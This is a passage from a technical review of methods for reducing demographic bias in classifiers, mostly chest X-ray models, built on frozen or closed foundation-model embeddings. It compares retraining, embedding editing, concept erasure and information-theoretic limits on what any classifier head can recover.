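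Resampling needs the least access of the three because it changes only the training examples, so a provider's fine-tuning service would be enough. A user with embeddings can also balance the head's training data by resampling.

### Changing the image instead of the backbone

Users of an embedding interface can also change the embeddings by editing the images they send. In *Debiased Noise Editing on Foundation Models for Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to predict sex from embeddings. They then learned a single pattern of faint noise, the same size as an X-ray, that makes the sex classifier fail when added to the images. A hospital would add the pattern to every X-ray, request the embeddings and train its disease classifier on them.

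Gradients with respect to the image make the pattern easier to find. Without them, the researchers tried small changes in several directions, kept the one that worked best against the sex classifier, and repeated the process.

They tested the method on CheXpert, with an open chest X-ray model standing in for a closed service. They skewed the training data so that disease was more common in one sex than the other. These are the results for pleural effusion.

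| Method | Gap in true positive rate between the sexes (percentage points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 57.0 | 72.9 |
| Group DRO on the head | 58.0 | 72.3 |
| Rebalanced batches for the head | 50.5 | 74.3 |
| Noise learned from queries alone | 25.0 | 72.8 |
| Noise learned with gradients | 23.0 | 75.1 |

On this task, editing the images reduced the gap much more than changing how the head was trained. Group DRO on the head helped with pneumonia, reducing the gap from 70 to 56 points, but adding noise learned from queries to the images reduced it to 27.

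A gap of 25 points is still large. The noise only has to defeat one sex classifier, so another classifier might still recover the patient's sex. The search can also take many queries, because testing each candidate pattern means requesting new embeddings.

### Penalising what the features contain

Instead of training an adversary, a developer can add a penalty for features that depend on the protected attribute. One measure of dependence is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. Its linear form is

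HSIC(z, s) = Σ_g ‖Cov(z, s_g)‖²

where s_g is 1 for members of group g and 0 for everyone else. This is zero when every feature has the same average in every group. Other forms can also detect non-linear dependence.

In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) tested an HSIC penalty on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, some of them labelled "attractive". An ordinary network trained to predict that label had a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points between women and men. Penalising HSIC across the whole embedding cut the gap to 26.6 points but lowered average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks positive cases, from 84.5 to 80.7. An adversarial method cut the gap only to 45.9 points but did not lower average precision.

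FairSplit, the team's own method, divides the embedding's dimensions into a "fair" set, which the head uses, and a "sensitive" set, which it doesn't. Training penalises HSIC in the fair set and rewards it in the sensitive set. To sort the dimensions, the algorithm calculates a value for each one:

b = V_group / (V_class + V_group)

V_class is how much the dimension varies among people with the same label, and V_group is how much it varies among people of the same sex. A dimension goes into the fair set if a running average of b is above 0.5, meaning its values cluster more by label than by sex. FairSplit reduced the gap on CelebA to 18.3 points, with an average precision of 80.4.

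FairSplit reduced the parity gap both with full fine-tuning and on frozen backbones. In the full fine-tuning test, the researchers predicted whether people in FairFace, another set of photos, were at least 30, and the gap fell from 23.0 points to 9.5. In the frozen test, they put a small trainable network after the features of CLIP, a widely used image and text model. They learned the fair set on CelebA while predicting high cheekbones, then trained a new head on the fair set to predict whether a person was young. The gap on that second task fell from 21.4 points to 9.1.

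The reductions are almost identical, at 59% and 57%, but the two runs used different photos, tasks and backbones, so we can't tell from them whether freezing the feature extractor makes debiasing less effective. The results do show that a user with only embeddings can sometimes narrow a gap a lot, since the team worked from CLIP embeddings that other researchers had already computed and released.

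Information about sex remained in the fair set. On the frozen CLIP features, linear probes identified sex with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each sex) of 50% to 64%, where guessing would score 50%, but non-linear probes reached 89% to 97%. A non-linear probe also reached 94.5% on the CelebA network that the team had trained end to end, so freezing alone doesn't explain the remaining information.

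Shkabrii and colleagues also proved a limit on the gap that can remain:

parity gap ≤ c · B · √(K·d) · √HSIC

The gap is the difference between the groups' average raw scores. B is the largest weight in the head, K is the number of classes, d is the number of dimensions in the fair set, and c grows as the smallest group shrinks. The limit applies only to linear heads, so it doesn't cover a more flexible head that could use the remaining information. The limit was also loose, at 2.0 times the measured gap on one dataset and 14.3 times on another.

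### Counterfactual text and small added modules

Developers can make counterfactual training examples for language models by swapping words such as "he" and "she". A model trained on both versions is less likely to associate an occupation with one gender. However, later training for a specific task can undo this effect, a problem researchers call fairness forgetting.

*PEFTDebias* (Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal, 2023) reports this for BERT, an early language model. Fine-tuning all of BERT's weights on text with racial terms swapped lowered its score on a test of racial stereotypes from 62.3 to 45.6, where 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences. But after further training to detect hate speech, the debiased model had slightly more racial bias than one that had skipped debiasing. The difference between the false positive rate for texts that mention race and the overall rate was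 1.07 for the debiased model and 1.01 for the other.

PEFTDebias tries to prevent forgetting by storing the debiasing in a small separate module. The developer first adds the module to the model and trains only the module on counterfactual text, then freezes it and trains the rest of the model on the task. The module can be a LoRA add-on, small extra layers called adapters, a sparse set of weight changes, or a learned prompt (trainable vectors placed before the input).

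The effect on bias depended on the type of module. On BiasBios, a dataset for testing gender bias in predictions of people's occupations, ordinary fine-tuning gave a gap in true positive rates of 13.05. A learned prompt reduced the gap to 11.98 and sparse changes reduced it to 12.04, but adapters raised it to 13.22 and LoRA to 13.67. Accuracy was about 81% with all five methods. The learned prompt helped more with hate speech, where it nearly halved the false positive difference, from 1.01 to 0.54.

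Training even a small module requires gradients that pass through the model, and the second phase of PEFTDebias also updates the model's own weights. A user with only an embedding interface can request embeddings for both versions of each sentence and train a head to give them the same answer, but the embeddings themselves would still differ.

### Repairing a classifier after training

A hospital may discover a bias only after it has a working classifier. *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt, 2022) presents two ways to debias such a classifier without retraining it from scratch. Both use held-out images labelled by disease and patient group, but the debiased classifier doesn't require a new patient's group as input.

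Their target is the equal opportunity difference, the gap in true positive rates. Training can't reduce this directly, because the rates change only when a patient's score crosses the threshold. The researchers therefore used the average scores of ill patients instead:

μ = (average score of ill patients in group A) − (average score of ill patients in group B)

If those averages are 0.66 and 0.54, μ is 0.12. Small changes to the weights produce small changes in μ, so the researchers can calculate its gradient.

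The simpler repair, bias gradient descent/ascent, fine-tunes the classifier for a few rounds using μ as the loss. It moves the weights down the gradient if the original gap is positive and up if the gap is negative. It then keeps the version with the smallest gap among those still accurate enough.

Pruning removes units inside the network. The algorithm estimates how much each unit contributes to the gap by averaging the gradient of μ with respect to the unit's activation over the held-out images. It switches off the most influential units, measures the gap and the accuracy again, and recalculates the influence of the remaining units. After a set number of rounds, it returns the version with the smallest gap among those that meet the accuracy requirement.

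The researchers tested both methods on MIMIC-CXR with two types of network. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, around the heart), the original gap between men and women was 0.05. With one network, VGG-16, pruning reduced it to 0.00 and bias gradient descent/ascent to 0.01, while balanced accuracy fell only from 0.77 to 0.76. The original gap was small, though, and even adding random noise to the weights reduced it to 0.03.

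The debiasing methods worked less well on pneumonia, where the gap between white and Hispanic or Latino patients was 0.14 before debiasing. Pruning reduced it to 0.09 in VGG-16 and 0.11 in ResNet-18, and bias gradient descent/ascent reduced it to 0.08 and 0.11. Adversarial fine-tuning barely changed it in either network. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had only about 1,000 held-out images for this task.

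Only equalised odds post-processing closed the pneumonia gap, and it needed no access to the network's internals. It changes some predicted labels at random, with probabilities that depend on the patient's group. The gap fell to 0.00 in VGG-16 and 0.01 in ResNet-18, while balanced accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.70. Unlike the other methods, it requires each new patient's ethnicity.

A user with embeddings could apply bias gradient descent/ascent to the head, or remove individual entries from the embedding as a crude form of pruning. Neither method would change the units that produced the embedding, and the study didn't test either on a frozen backbone.

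### Problems that access doesn't solve

Most of these methods need to know which group each training example belongs to, and mistakes in that information can cancel the benefit. When Shkabrii and colleagues removed 30% of the sex labels in CelebA, FairSplit's parity gap rose from 18.3 points to 28.0, still well below the original 52.8. When 30% of the labels were wrong instead, the improvement disappeared. Kim and colleagues do without group labels by clustering the embeddings within each class and treating the clusters as groups. Users of an embedding interface could do this clustering too, although the clusters may not match the groups they care about.

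Even if the labels are correct, there may be too few of them. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that Group DRO is sensitive to noisy examples from minority groups early in training. If the smallest group contains several mislabelled X-rays, the group's error will look high and training will concentrate on the mislabelled images. The paper's method starts with equal group weights and adapts them only once the head has stabilised. It also uses different learning rates for different layers, to avoid destroying useful features the backbone has already learned.

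Training the feature extractor can require substantial computing power. Yi and colleagues used six A100 GPUs, which are data-centre processors. Developers may also have to repeat the training to choose settings. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) notes that a common form of group DRO requires training a new model for every candidate value of the setting that limits how far the group weights can move. Repeated training takes much more computing power for a large backbone than for a small head.

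Training on local data can also introduce bias. In the noise-editing study, the 57-point gap appeared after the researchers trained only a head, on data in which disease was more common in one sex. Fine-tuning the backbone on such data would give the model more ways to learn the same shortcut. In the study by Yi and colleagues, training a new head on 10% of the labelled X-rays increased the debiased model's racial gap from 6.0 to 8.7 points, although the gap between the sexes fell from 8.7 to 5.1.

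Finally, some trade-offs come from the population rather than the model. Effusion is more common in the hospital's group A, so a classifier that flagged the same share of each group, leaving no parity gap, would have to make mistakes. Shkabrii and colleagues cite a proof that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence minus the parity gap. Prevalence differs by 10 percentage points between the hospital's groups, so without a parity gap the error rates would add up to at least 10 points, and changing the backbone can't lower that minimum.

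The table shows the least access that each method needs, and what a user can still do with embeddings alone.

| Method | Minimum access for the full method | What embeddings alone allow |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with gradient reversal | Gradients through the backbone and a way to update its weights | Training an added layer and head against the adversary |
| Group DRO on the whole network | Gradients through the backbone and a way to update its weights | Group DRO on the head |
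| HSIC penalty or FairSplit, end to end | Gradients through the backbone and a way to update its weights | Penalising or splitting the output of an added layer |
| Fine-tuning on rebalanced or counterfactual data | Control of the training examples, if the provider runs the training | Training the head on rebalanced or counterfactual examples |
| PEFTDebias | Gradients through the model, a way to add a module, and a way to update the other weights | Training a head to treat both versions of a text alike |
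| Pruning | Activations and gradients inside the network, and a way to switch units off | Removing entries from the embedding |
| Bias gradient descent/ascent | Gradients through the network and a way to update its weights | Updating the head |
| Learned noise on images | Embeddings of edited images | The full method, using more queries than with gradients |
| Equalised odds post-processing | Predicted labels and each patient's group | The full method, applied to the head's predictions |

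## What can no head recover once the features are fixed?

However many heads users of an embedding interface train, every head starts from the same embeddings. If an ill patient's X-ray and a healthy patient's X-ray produce identical embeddings, no head can distinguish them. Exact matches are rare, but within a patient group, the embeddings of ill and healthy patients can overlap enough to limit how well any head works for that group.

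### Features add no information

Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the diagnosis, X the image and Z = f(X) the embedding. The backbone receives only the image, so whatever Z reveals about the diagnosis must come from X. The data-processing inequality states this as

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

An embedding can't hold more information about the diagnosis than the image does, and the head's score can't hold more than the embedding. Fine-tuning the backbone can preserve more of the image's information, but it can't go beyond what the image contains, so detecting a disease that leaves no trace on an X-ray requires a different test.

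This raises the question of why anyone uses a backbone, if it can only lose information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, answer with the example of an encrypted message. It contains everything the original did, but a reader without enough computing power can't use it. Decryption makes the information usable without adding any. They define usable information relative to V, the set of predictors that someone is able to run, such as all linear classifiers:

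I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average error that any predictor in V can achieve when given X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest without X. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the right answer. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when X is processed. A linear classifier usually does badly on raw pixels and much better on a good embedding of the same image. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about text, where embeddings are easier to learn from than counts of short word sequences.

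### A ceiling for each group

The total variation distance measures how different two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap at all. For a group g, let P_g(S) be the share of ill patients whose embeddings fall in some region S, and let Q_g(S) be the share of healthy patients whose embeddings do. The distance is the largest difference that any region gives:

TV(P_g, Q_g) = max over S of |P_g(S) − Q_g(S)|

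This distance is also a ceiling on Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The proof is short. Every head flags the embeddings in some region S and leaves the rest. Its true positive rate in group g is P_g(S) and its false positive rate is Q_g(S), so

J_g = P_g(S) − Q_g(S) ≤ TV(P_g, Q_g)

A head that decides partly at random is a mixture of deterministic heads, so its J is an average of theirs and can't exceed the ceiling either. A head can reach the ceiling for one group by flagging every embedding that is more common among that group's ill patients than among its healthy ones.

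*Fair Representation* (2021) uses the same distance, total variation (TV), to measure how well features separate two classes, and gives the best possible balanced accuracy as (1 + TV)/2. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) gives the lowest possible error when both classes are equally common as ½ − ½TV. If the distance is 0.4, no head can have a balanced accuracy above 70%.

The data-processing inequality has a version for this distance too. Any rule for flagging embeddings is also a rule for flagging images, because the backbone maps each image to a single embedding. The distance between ill and healthy patients therefore can't be larger for the embeddings than for the images. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) relies on a more general form, which covers a family of distances and allows random processing.

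### A worked example

Suppose an embedding has only one entry, which is either positive or negative. In group A, it is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so the ceiling on J is 0.8. In group B, it is positive for 70% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the ceiling is 0.4.

Only four fixed rules are possible for group B. Flagging the positives gives a J of 0.4, flagging the negatives gives −0.4, and flagging everyone or no one gives 0. Random mixtures of these rules give values in between. To make J equal in both groups, the hospital has to lower J in group A.

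The classifier could equalize the two groups' error rates by reversing a random quarter of its results in group A. The true positive rate there would fall from 0.9 to 0.7 and the false positive rate would rise from 0.1 to 0.3, matching group B. The classifier would miss 20 more of every 100 ill patients in group A, and nobody in group B would be better off.

If the hospital equalises only the true positive rates, it can leave group A's predictions unchanged. In group B, it would flag all the predicted positives and a random two-thirds of the predicted negatives. This would catch 90% of ill patients but also flag 77% of healthy ones, and J in group B would fall from 0.4 to 0.13.

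Now suppose someone updates the backbone so that it also extracts a second sign of the disease. In group B, this sign is positive for 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and it is independent of the first sign among ill patients and among healthy ones. Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of group B's patients with each combination.

| First sign | Second sign | Share of ill patients | Share of healthy patients | Difference |
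|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 0.56 | 0.03 | +0.53 |
| Negative | Positive | 0.24 | 0.07 | +0.17 |
| Positive | Negative | 0.14 | 0.27 | −0.13 |
| Negative | Negative | 0.06 | 0.63 | −0.57 |

The best head flags the combinations with a positive difference, which are those that include the second sign. Group B's ceiling is therefore 0.53 + 0.17 = 0.70. The first sign no longer changes the best decision for anyone in the group, although it would still help estimate how likely each patient is to be ill.

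*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) works through a similar case with continuous measurements, using Chernoff information, another measure of how easy two distributions are to tell apart. Collecting one more feature raises the disadvantaged group's Chernoff information from 9/8 to 5/4. The new feature helps a group only if it reveals something about the outcome that the existing features don't.

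### Levelling down

Reversing correct results in group A is an example of levelling down. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) uses the term for fairness achieved by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. It reports that many popular fairness methods have this effect, which may conflict with a doctor's duty to do no harm.

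A gap of zero between subgroups can even mean that a classifier has stopped working. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes an audit of a content-moderation system that combines video with text. Without the video, the gap in false positive rates fell from 7.97 percentage points to zero, but only because the system flagged everything. Its accuracy fell from 94.94% to 74.68%.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out how far a classifier must lower its performance on better-served groups to satisfy equalised odds, which requires equal true and false positive rates across groups. For each group, they plotted the highest true positive rate that a score can achieve at each false positive rate. Under equalised odds, the best classifier can only match the lowest of these curves at each false positive rate, so the worst-served group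 there limits the true positive rate for every group.

Hardt and colleagues saw the loss of accuracy under equalised odds as an advantage, because it gives the decision-maker a reason to collect better features. But that assumes the decision-maker can improve the features. A hospital that uses a closed backbone would lose accuracy, while only the developer could update the backbone.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, propose "levelling up" with minimum rate constraints, which set a standard that every group must meet instead of requiring equal results. This removes the reason to harm group A, but it can't improve the best result that any head can achieve for group B with the same features. If the hospital required a J of at least 0.6 in both groups, no head on the original feature could comply, but one that used the second sign could.

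### Missing, misweighted or entangled

A head can perform poorly on a group even when a better head could perform well using the same embedding. The remedy depends on whether the information the head needs is missing from the embedding, weighted incorrectly by the head, or entangled with the protected attribute.

If the features lack the information, as they at first lacked the second sign, no head can exceed the ceiling. The hospital then needs different features, from an updated backbone, another model or another test.

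Information is misweighted when the embedding contains it but the head uses it poorly. Suppose both signs are in the embedding, but most training patients come from group A, where only the first sign is useful. The head may learn to ignore the second sign, leaving J at 0.4 in group B when 0.70 is possible. Retraining the head with more weight on group B could fix this, and the embedding often does already contain useful features.

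Entanglement is harder to detect from each group's ceiling. Suppose an entry is 0 for healthy patients and 1 for ill patients in group A, but 1 for healthy patients and 2 for ill patients in group B. Within each group, the entry separates ill from healthy patients perfectly, so both ceilings are 1. But a value of 1 could mean an ill patient in A or a healthy one in B. A head that flags everything above 0.5 is perfect for A but flags everyone in B. Raising the threshold to 1.5 makes the head perfect for B, but it then misses every ill patient in A.

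The hospital can solve this by giving the head each patient's group or by using a separate threshold for each group. Another entry in the embedding might also reveal the group. If the hospital can't use either option, for instance because it has decided not to use race, the entanglement limits what it can do even though neither group's ceiling is low.

Removing information about the group from the embedding can increase classification errors. When a disease is more common in one group, any feature that reveals the disease also reveals something about the group. According to *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, making the features look alike across groups forces the classifier to make errors. If the embeddings had the same distribution in both groups, every head would flag both groups at the same rate and would make at least the minimum error that equal rates require.

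Users can sometimes reduce entanglement without changing the backbone, as Shkabrii and colleagues did with FairSplit on frozen features. They kept the separation they had already learned, so they didn't need sex labels to train the head for the second task.

### Estimating the ceiling from embeddings

The hospital can't calculate the total variation distance directly from its patients' embeddings. Each X-ray's embedding contains thousands of numbers, so nearly every patient has a unique one, and a flexible enough head could memorise the training patients and separate them perfectly. The hospital therefore has to test its heads on patients left out of training.

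*Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) estimates the distance by training a classifier to tell two samples apart. For the hospital, this means training several kinds of head to separate ill from healthy patients in group B, choosing the best one on one set of patients and measuring its J on another. Apart from sampling error, this J can't exceed the true ceiling, but it may be well below the ceiling if none of the heads was good enough.

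Suppose the current head has a J of 0.4 in group B. If a new head reaches 0.65, the information was in the embedding and the old head misweighted it. If a head can raise J in B without lowering it in A only when it is also given the patient's group, entanglement is the more likely explanation. If every head stays near 0.4, the embedding may lack the information. To find out whether the images contain it, the hospital can train a conventional network on them or ask radiologists to read them. If either does much better than the heads, the backbone has probably lost useful information.

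The 2023 audit of CXR Foundation made part of this comparison and found that the DenseNet detected effusion in Black patients better than the heads did. This is consistent with information missing from the features, but it doesn't establish the highest J any head could reach for Black patients, because the auditors didn't aim for that when they trained the heads and set the thresholds.

Too little training data can also look like missing information in the features. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide the difference in errors between groups into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available features. Bias arises when the type of model suits one group better than another, and variance when the model depends too much on which examples were in the training set. They prove that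 if noise differs between groups, equalizing expected errors requires either adding information or making the model worse than the best possible one.

To separate these causes, they train a model on increasingly large samples and fit a curve to each group's error:

error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. More examples would help if the gap between groups shrinks as n grows. On census data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%, but the fitted curves suggested that a gap of about 0.04 would remain with unlimited data.

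Estimates of the noise itself are less dependable. For the same census task, a nearest-neighbour method gave a lowest achievable error of 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Another method gave 0.1% to 4% for men, which doesn't overlap with the first range. Chen, Johansson and Sontag acknowledge that, without assumptions about the data, no such estimate is certain to approach the true value as data grow.

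A hospital would also face sampling error. With only 50 ill patients in group B, it couldn't reliably distinguish a ceiling of 0.50 from one of 0.60.

A probe can also fail because it is too weak to use information that the features contain. Suppose that patients are ill when exactly one of two feature entries is positive, and that all four sign combinations are equally common. A linear probe couldn't reliably separate ill from healthy patients, but a small non-linear network could do it perfectly. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the linear probe's failure shows only a lack of information that linear classifiers can use.

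In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, plots of the directions in which the embeddings varied most showed no clear separation by protected attributes, which suggested that the embeddings didn't encode them. But performance still differed between groups, so the researchers trained nearest-neighbour and neural-network classifiers, and these showed that the embeddings did encode the attributes.

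Researchers can also estimate the limit that the data impose on any model. Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, estimated which combinations of accuracy and fairness are achievable for a given task, and found that features from most of the more than 1,000 pretrained models they tested fell far short. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) suggests using such estimates to choose a pretrained model and to judge how much fine-tuning could improve it. It also describes a formula for the near-optimal trade-off on frozen features. A large gap between the limit for the frozen features and the limit for the data would suggest that the backbone, rather than the head, is the constraint.

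### When the interface leaves information out

Information can also be lost between the backbone and the user. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested five frozen image models, including Rad-DINO and Google's MedSigLIP, in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*. All five divide an image into small squares, called patches, and compute a vector for each. They also compute a summary vector for the whole image, which people usually use as the embedding.

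The researchers used 492,724 chest X-rays from three collections. In each test, they made a small change to half of the images, such as adding a dot, blurring a small square or adding a faint texture like that of lung disease. They trained linear probes to tell altered images from unaltered ones, using either the summary vector, the average of all the patch vectors, or the average of only those patches that overlapped the change.

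They also tested real lesions that radiologists had outlined in 3,543 X-rays. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five models. The results for artificial changes come from one of the three collections.

| What the probe looked for | Summary vector | Average of all patches | Patches at the known location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, 4 × 4 pixels | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.994–1.000 |
| Fine texture, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.500–0.527 | 0.500–0.533 | 0.999–1.000 |
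| Vertical motion blur, 64 × 64 pixels | 0.527–0.726 | 0.528–0.726 | 1.000 |
| Real calcifications | 0.658–0.811 | 0.698–0.809 | 0.900–0.975 |
| Real nodules | 0.688–0.836 | 0.737–0.841 | 0.899–0.964 |
| Real masses | 0.562–0.862 | 0.680–0.820 | 0.948–0.991 |

The abstract reports AUCs of 0.500 to 0.524 for the summary vectors, close to chance. Most results for the smallest changes fall in that range, but MedSigLIP reached 0.604 on 8-pixel squares, and the larger blurs were easier to detect.

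The loss came from condensing the patches into one vector, not from the weights, since all three kinds of features came from the same run of the same model. Muthyala and colleagues think the small signal gets diluted, because each patch in an image with 4,096 patches contributes only about 1/4,096 of the average. The information would seem to be missing from the model to a user who receives only the summary vector. The provider could supply it by also returning the patch vectors, without changing or releasing any weights.

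Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the problem. The same summary vectors gave AUCs of 0.642 to 0.913 for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and lung lesions of all sizes. But when the researchers separated small lesions from large ones, the AUC with Rad-DINO's summary vector was 0.854 for larger nodules and 0.611 for smaller ones.

The patch-level scores show what is possible when the lesion's location is already known. A practical system would have to find the lesion first, and Muthyala and colleagues didn't build one that does. For real lesions, they compared the outlined areas with random areas of the same size in other X-rays. Some of those random areas may have been outside the lungs, so the probe could have gained accuracy by recognising lung tissue.

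The near-perfect scores for the smallest changes are also hard to reconcile with one of the study's own checks. The models shrink each X-ray before processing it, so a 4-pixel blur ends up only one or two pixels wide. When the researchers instead added changes at the size the models process, neither the summary vector nor the patches revealed a 4-pixel change. For changes of 16 and 32 pixels, the patches still did better, with AUCs of 0.692 to 0.994 compared with 0.505 to 0.895 for the summary vector, but their advantage was smaller than in the main test. The probe in the main test may have partly detected how the researchers selected the patches.

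"Discard" in the title is stronger than the evidence allows, because the researchers tested the embeddings only with linear probes. In their own results, a linear classifier given the exact square of pixels containing an 8-pixel blur had an AUC of 0.498, while a fine-tuned network reached 0.983. A non-linear head might likewise find something in the summary vectors that the linear probes missed.

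Muthyala and colleagues didn't compare results by sex, race or age, so their study doesn't show that summary vectors cause demographic gaps. Summary vectors could cause a gap if one group tended to have smaller lesions when X-rayed, but nobody tested this. Richer features might not narrow a gap either. Gupta and colleagues built more accurate heads by using several layers of Rad-DINO, but these heads didn't consistently shrink the differences between groups.

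## How much bias can be removed from frozen features?

People who receive only embeddings can't restore information that the backbone left out. But if the embeddings contain the information and the head misuses it, they can fix the head, which removed most of a large bias in some experiments. These experiments are the main evidence against the claim that a closed backbone blocks debiasing.

### Retraining only the head

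*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto photos of land or water. In the training images, 95% of the birds are on the expected background, and the smallest group of exceptions has only 56 images. A network trained normally had an average accuracy of 98.1%, but only 74.9% in its worst group.

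The features described the birds well, but the head gave too much weight to the background. When the researchers put the birds on plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for a network trained on the original images, and from 38.4% to 94% for one that had never seen a bird on the wrong background.

Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the backbone and replaces the head. The user builds a small balanced set by keeping every example from the smallest group and drawing a random sample of the same size from each of the others. The new head is a logistic regression on the features, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. The penalty matters because Waterbirds provides about 500 examples for 2,048 features. The user repeats this with ten random samples and averages the weights.

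The table compares worst-group accuracy (in percent) with ordinary training, with a new head, and with group DRO on the whole network.

| Task and shortcut | Ordinary training | New head | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird type | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA: blond hair (sex) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI: whether sentences contradict each other (words like "no") | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
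| CivilComments: toxic comments (mentions of identity groups) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

A new head did about as well as group DRO on three of the four tasks, with a small fraction of the compute. However, average accuracy fell, from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. The method worked on CelebA even when the backbone's training images included no blond men, with a worst-group accuracy of 89.0%.

These backbones weren't closed, though. The researchers fine-tuned each one on the task before freezing it and replacing the head. A hospital with only an embedding interface can't fine-tune the backbone. Its situation is closer to another of their tests, in which they trained the new head on features from a network trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos. In that test, worst-group accuracy was 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA.

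Kirichenko and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole ImageNet network on the balanced data and got 89.3% for birds and 84.4% for hair colour. Freezing the backbone lowered the result by less than one point for birds and about 11 points for hair colour. The audit of CXR Foundation couldn't include a similar comparison because nobody could fine-tune the same backbone. The loss from freezing evidently depends a lot on the task, so we can't infer the loss for X-rays from these two results.

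The features can also represent the relevant information too poorly for any new head to correct the bias. In one test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photo of a car or truck, and the digit matched the label in every training image. The network learned the digit, which was easier, and a new head couldn't reliably identify the vehicle from the network's features. A new head could do so when the digit matched the label in only 99% of the training images.

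Better worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the new head doesn't rely on the shortcut, either. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) mapped which parts of an image activate individual features in the retrained classifiers. This matters because a single feature may respond to both the bird and the water, and changing that feature's weight can't separate them.

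Results on X-rays have been weaker. In the noise-editing study by Jin and colleagues, rebalancing the head's training batches only slightly narrowed the gap between the sexes on pleural effusion. That method differs somewhat from the one used by Kirichenko and colleagues, who stress that discarding surplus examples from the larger groups works much better than sampling the small groups more often, and that the examples should be ones the backbone hasn't trained on. A hospital with group labels for a few hundred patients could try their version with any embedding interface.

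### Erasing an attribute from the embedding

A user can try to remove an attribute from the embeddings, which is called concept erasure, instead of retraining the head to ignore it. Shkabrii and colleagues' FairSplit similarly sets aside the dimensions most related to sex. *LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which uses a formula instead of a training loop.

The method relies on a simple condition. Linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at predicting a patient's group exactly when the average embedding is the same in every group:

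E[z | group A] = E[z | group B]

Half of the proof is simple. Classifiers usually train on a convex loss, which means that replacing a set of scores with their average never increases the average loss. So if you replaced every patient's embedding with the average for their group, a linear classifier's loss would stay the same or fall. If the group averages are identical, every patient would then have the same embedding, and the classifier would have to give them all the same score. A linear classifier therefore can't get a lower loss from the original embeddings than it would by giving every patient the same score.

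To equalise the averages, LEACE computes

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ)

where μ is the average embedding over all patients. W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, this removes a single direction. Among all linear formulas that equalise the averages, LEACE changes the embeddings least, as measured by the average squared distance.

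Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated entries. The first averages 2 for men and 0 for women, while the second averages 5 for both. LEACE sets everyone's first entry to the overall average and leaves the second unchanged. This also removes any other information found only in the first entry, such as a sign of disease.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If an entry is always 0 for women and −1 or 1 equally often for men, both averages are 0, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. A nonlinear classifier could still determine each patient's sex by squaring the entry.

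Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, applied LEACE to frozen embeddings of CheXpert X-rays from 15,000 patients. They erased sex, race and age together, then trained small neural-network heads on the erased embeddings. For each group, they measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of abnormal X-rays that the head labelled as normal. The table shows how much higher each group's rate was than the reference group's. The reference group was patients aged 60 to 80 for age and white patients for race. BiomedCLIP is a general biomedical model trained on images and text.

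| Group | BiomedCLIP, original | BiomedCLIP, erased | RAD-DINO, original | RAD-DINO, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black patients | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

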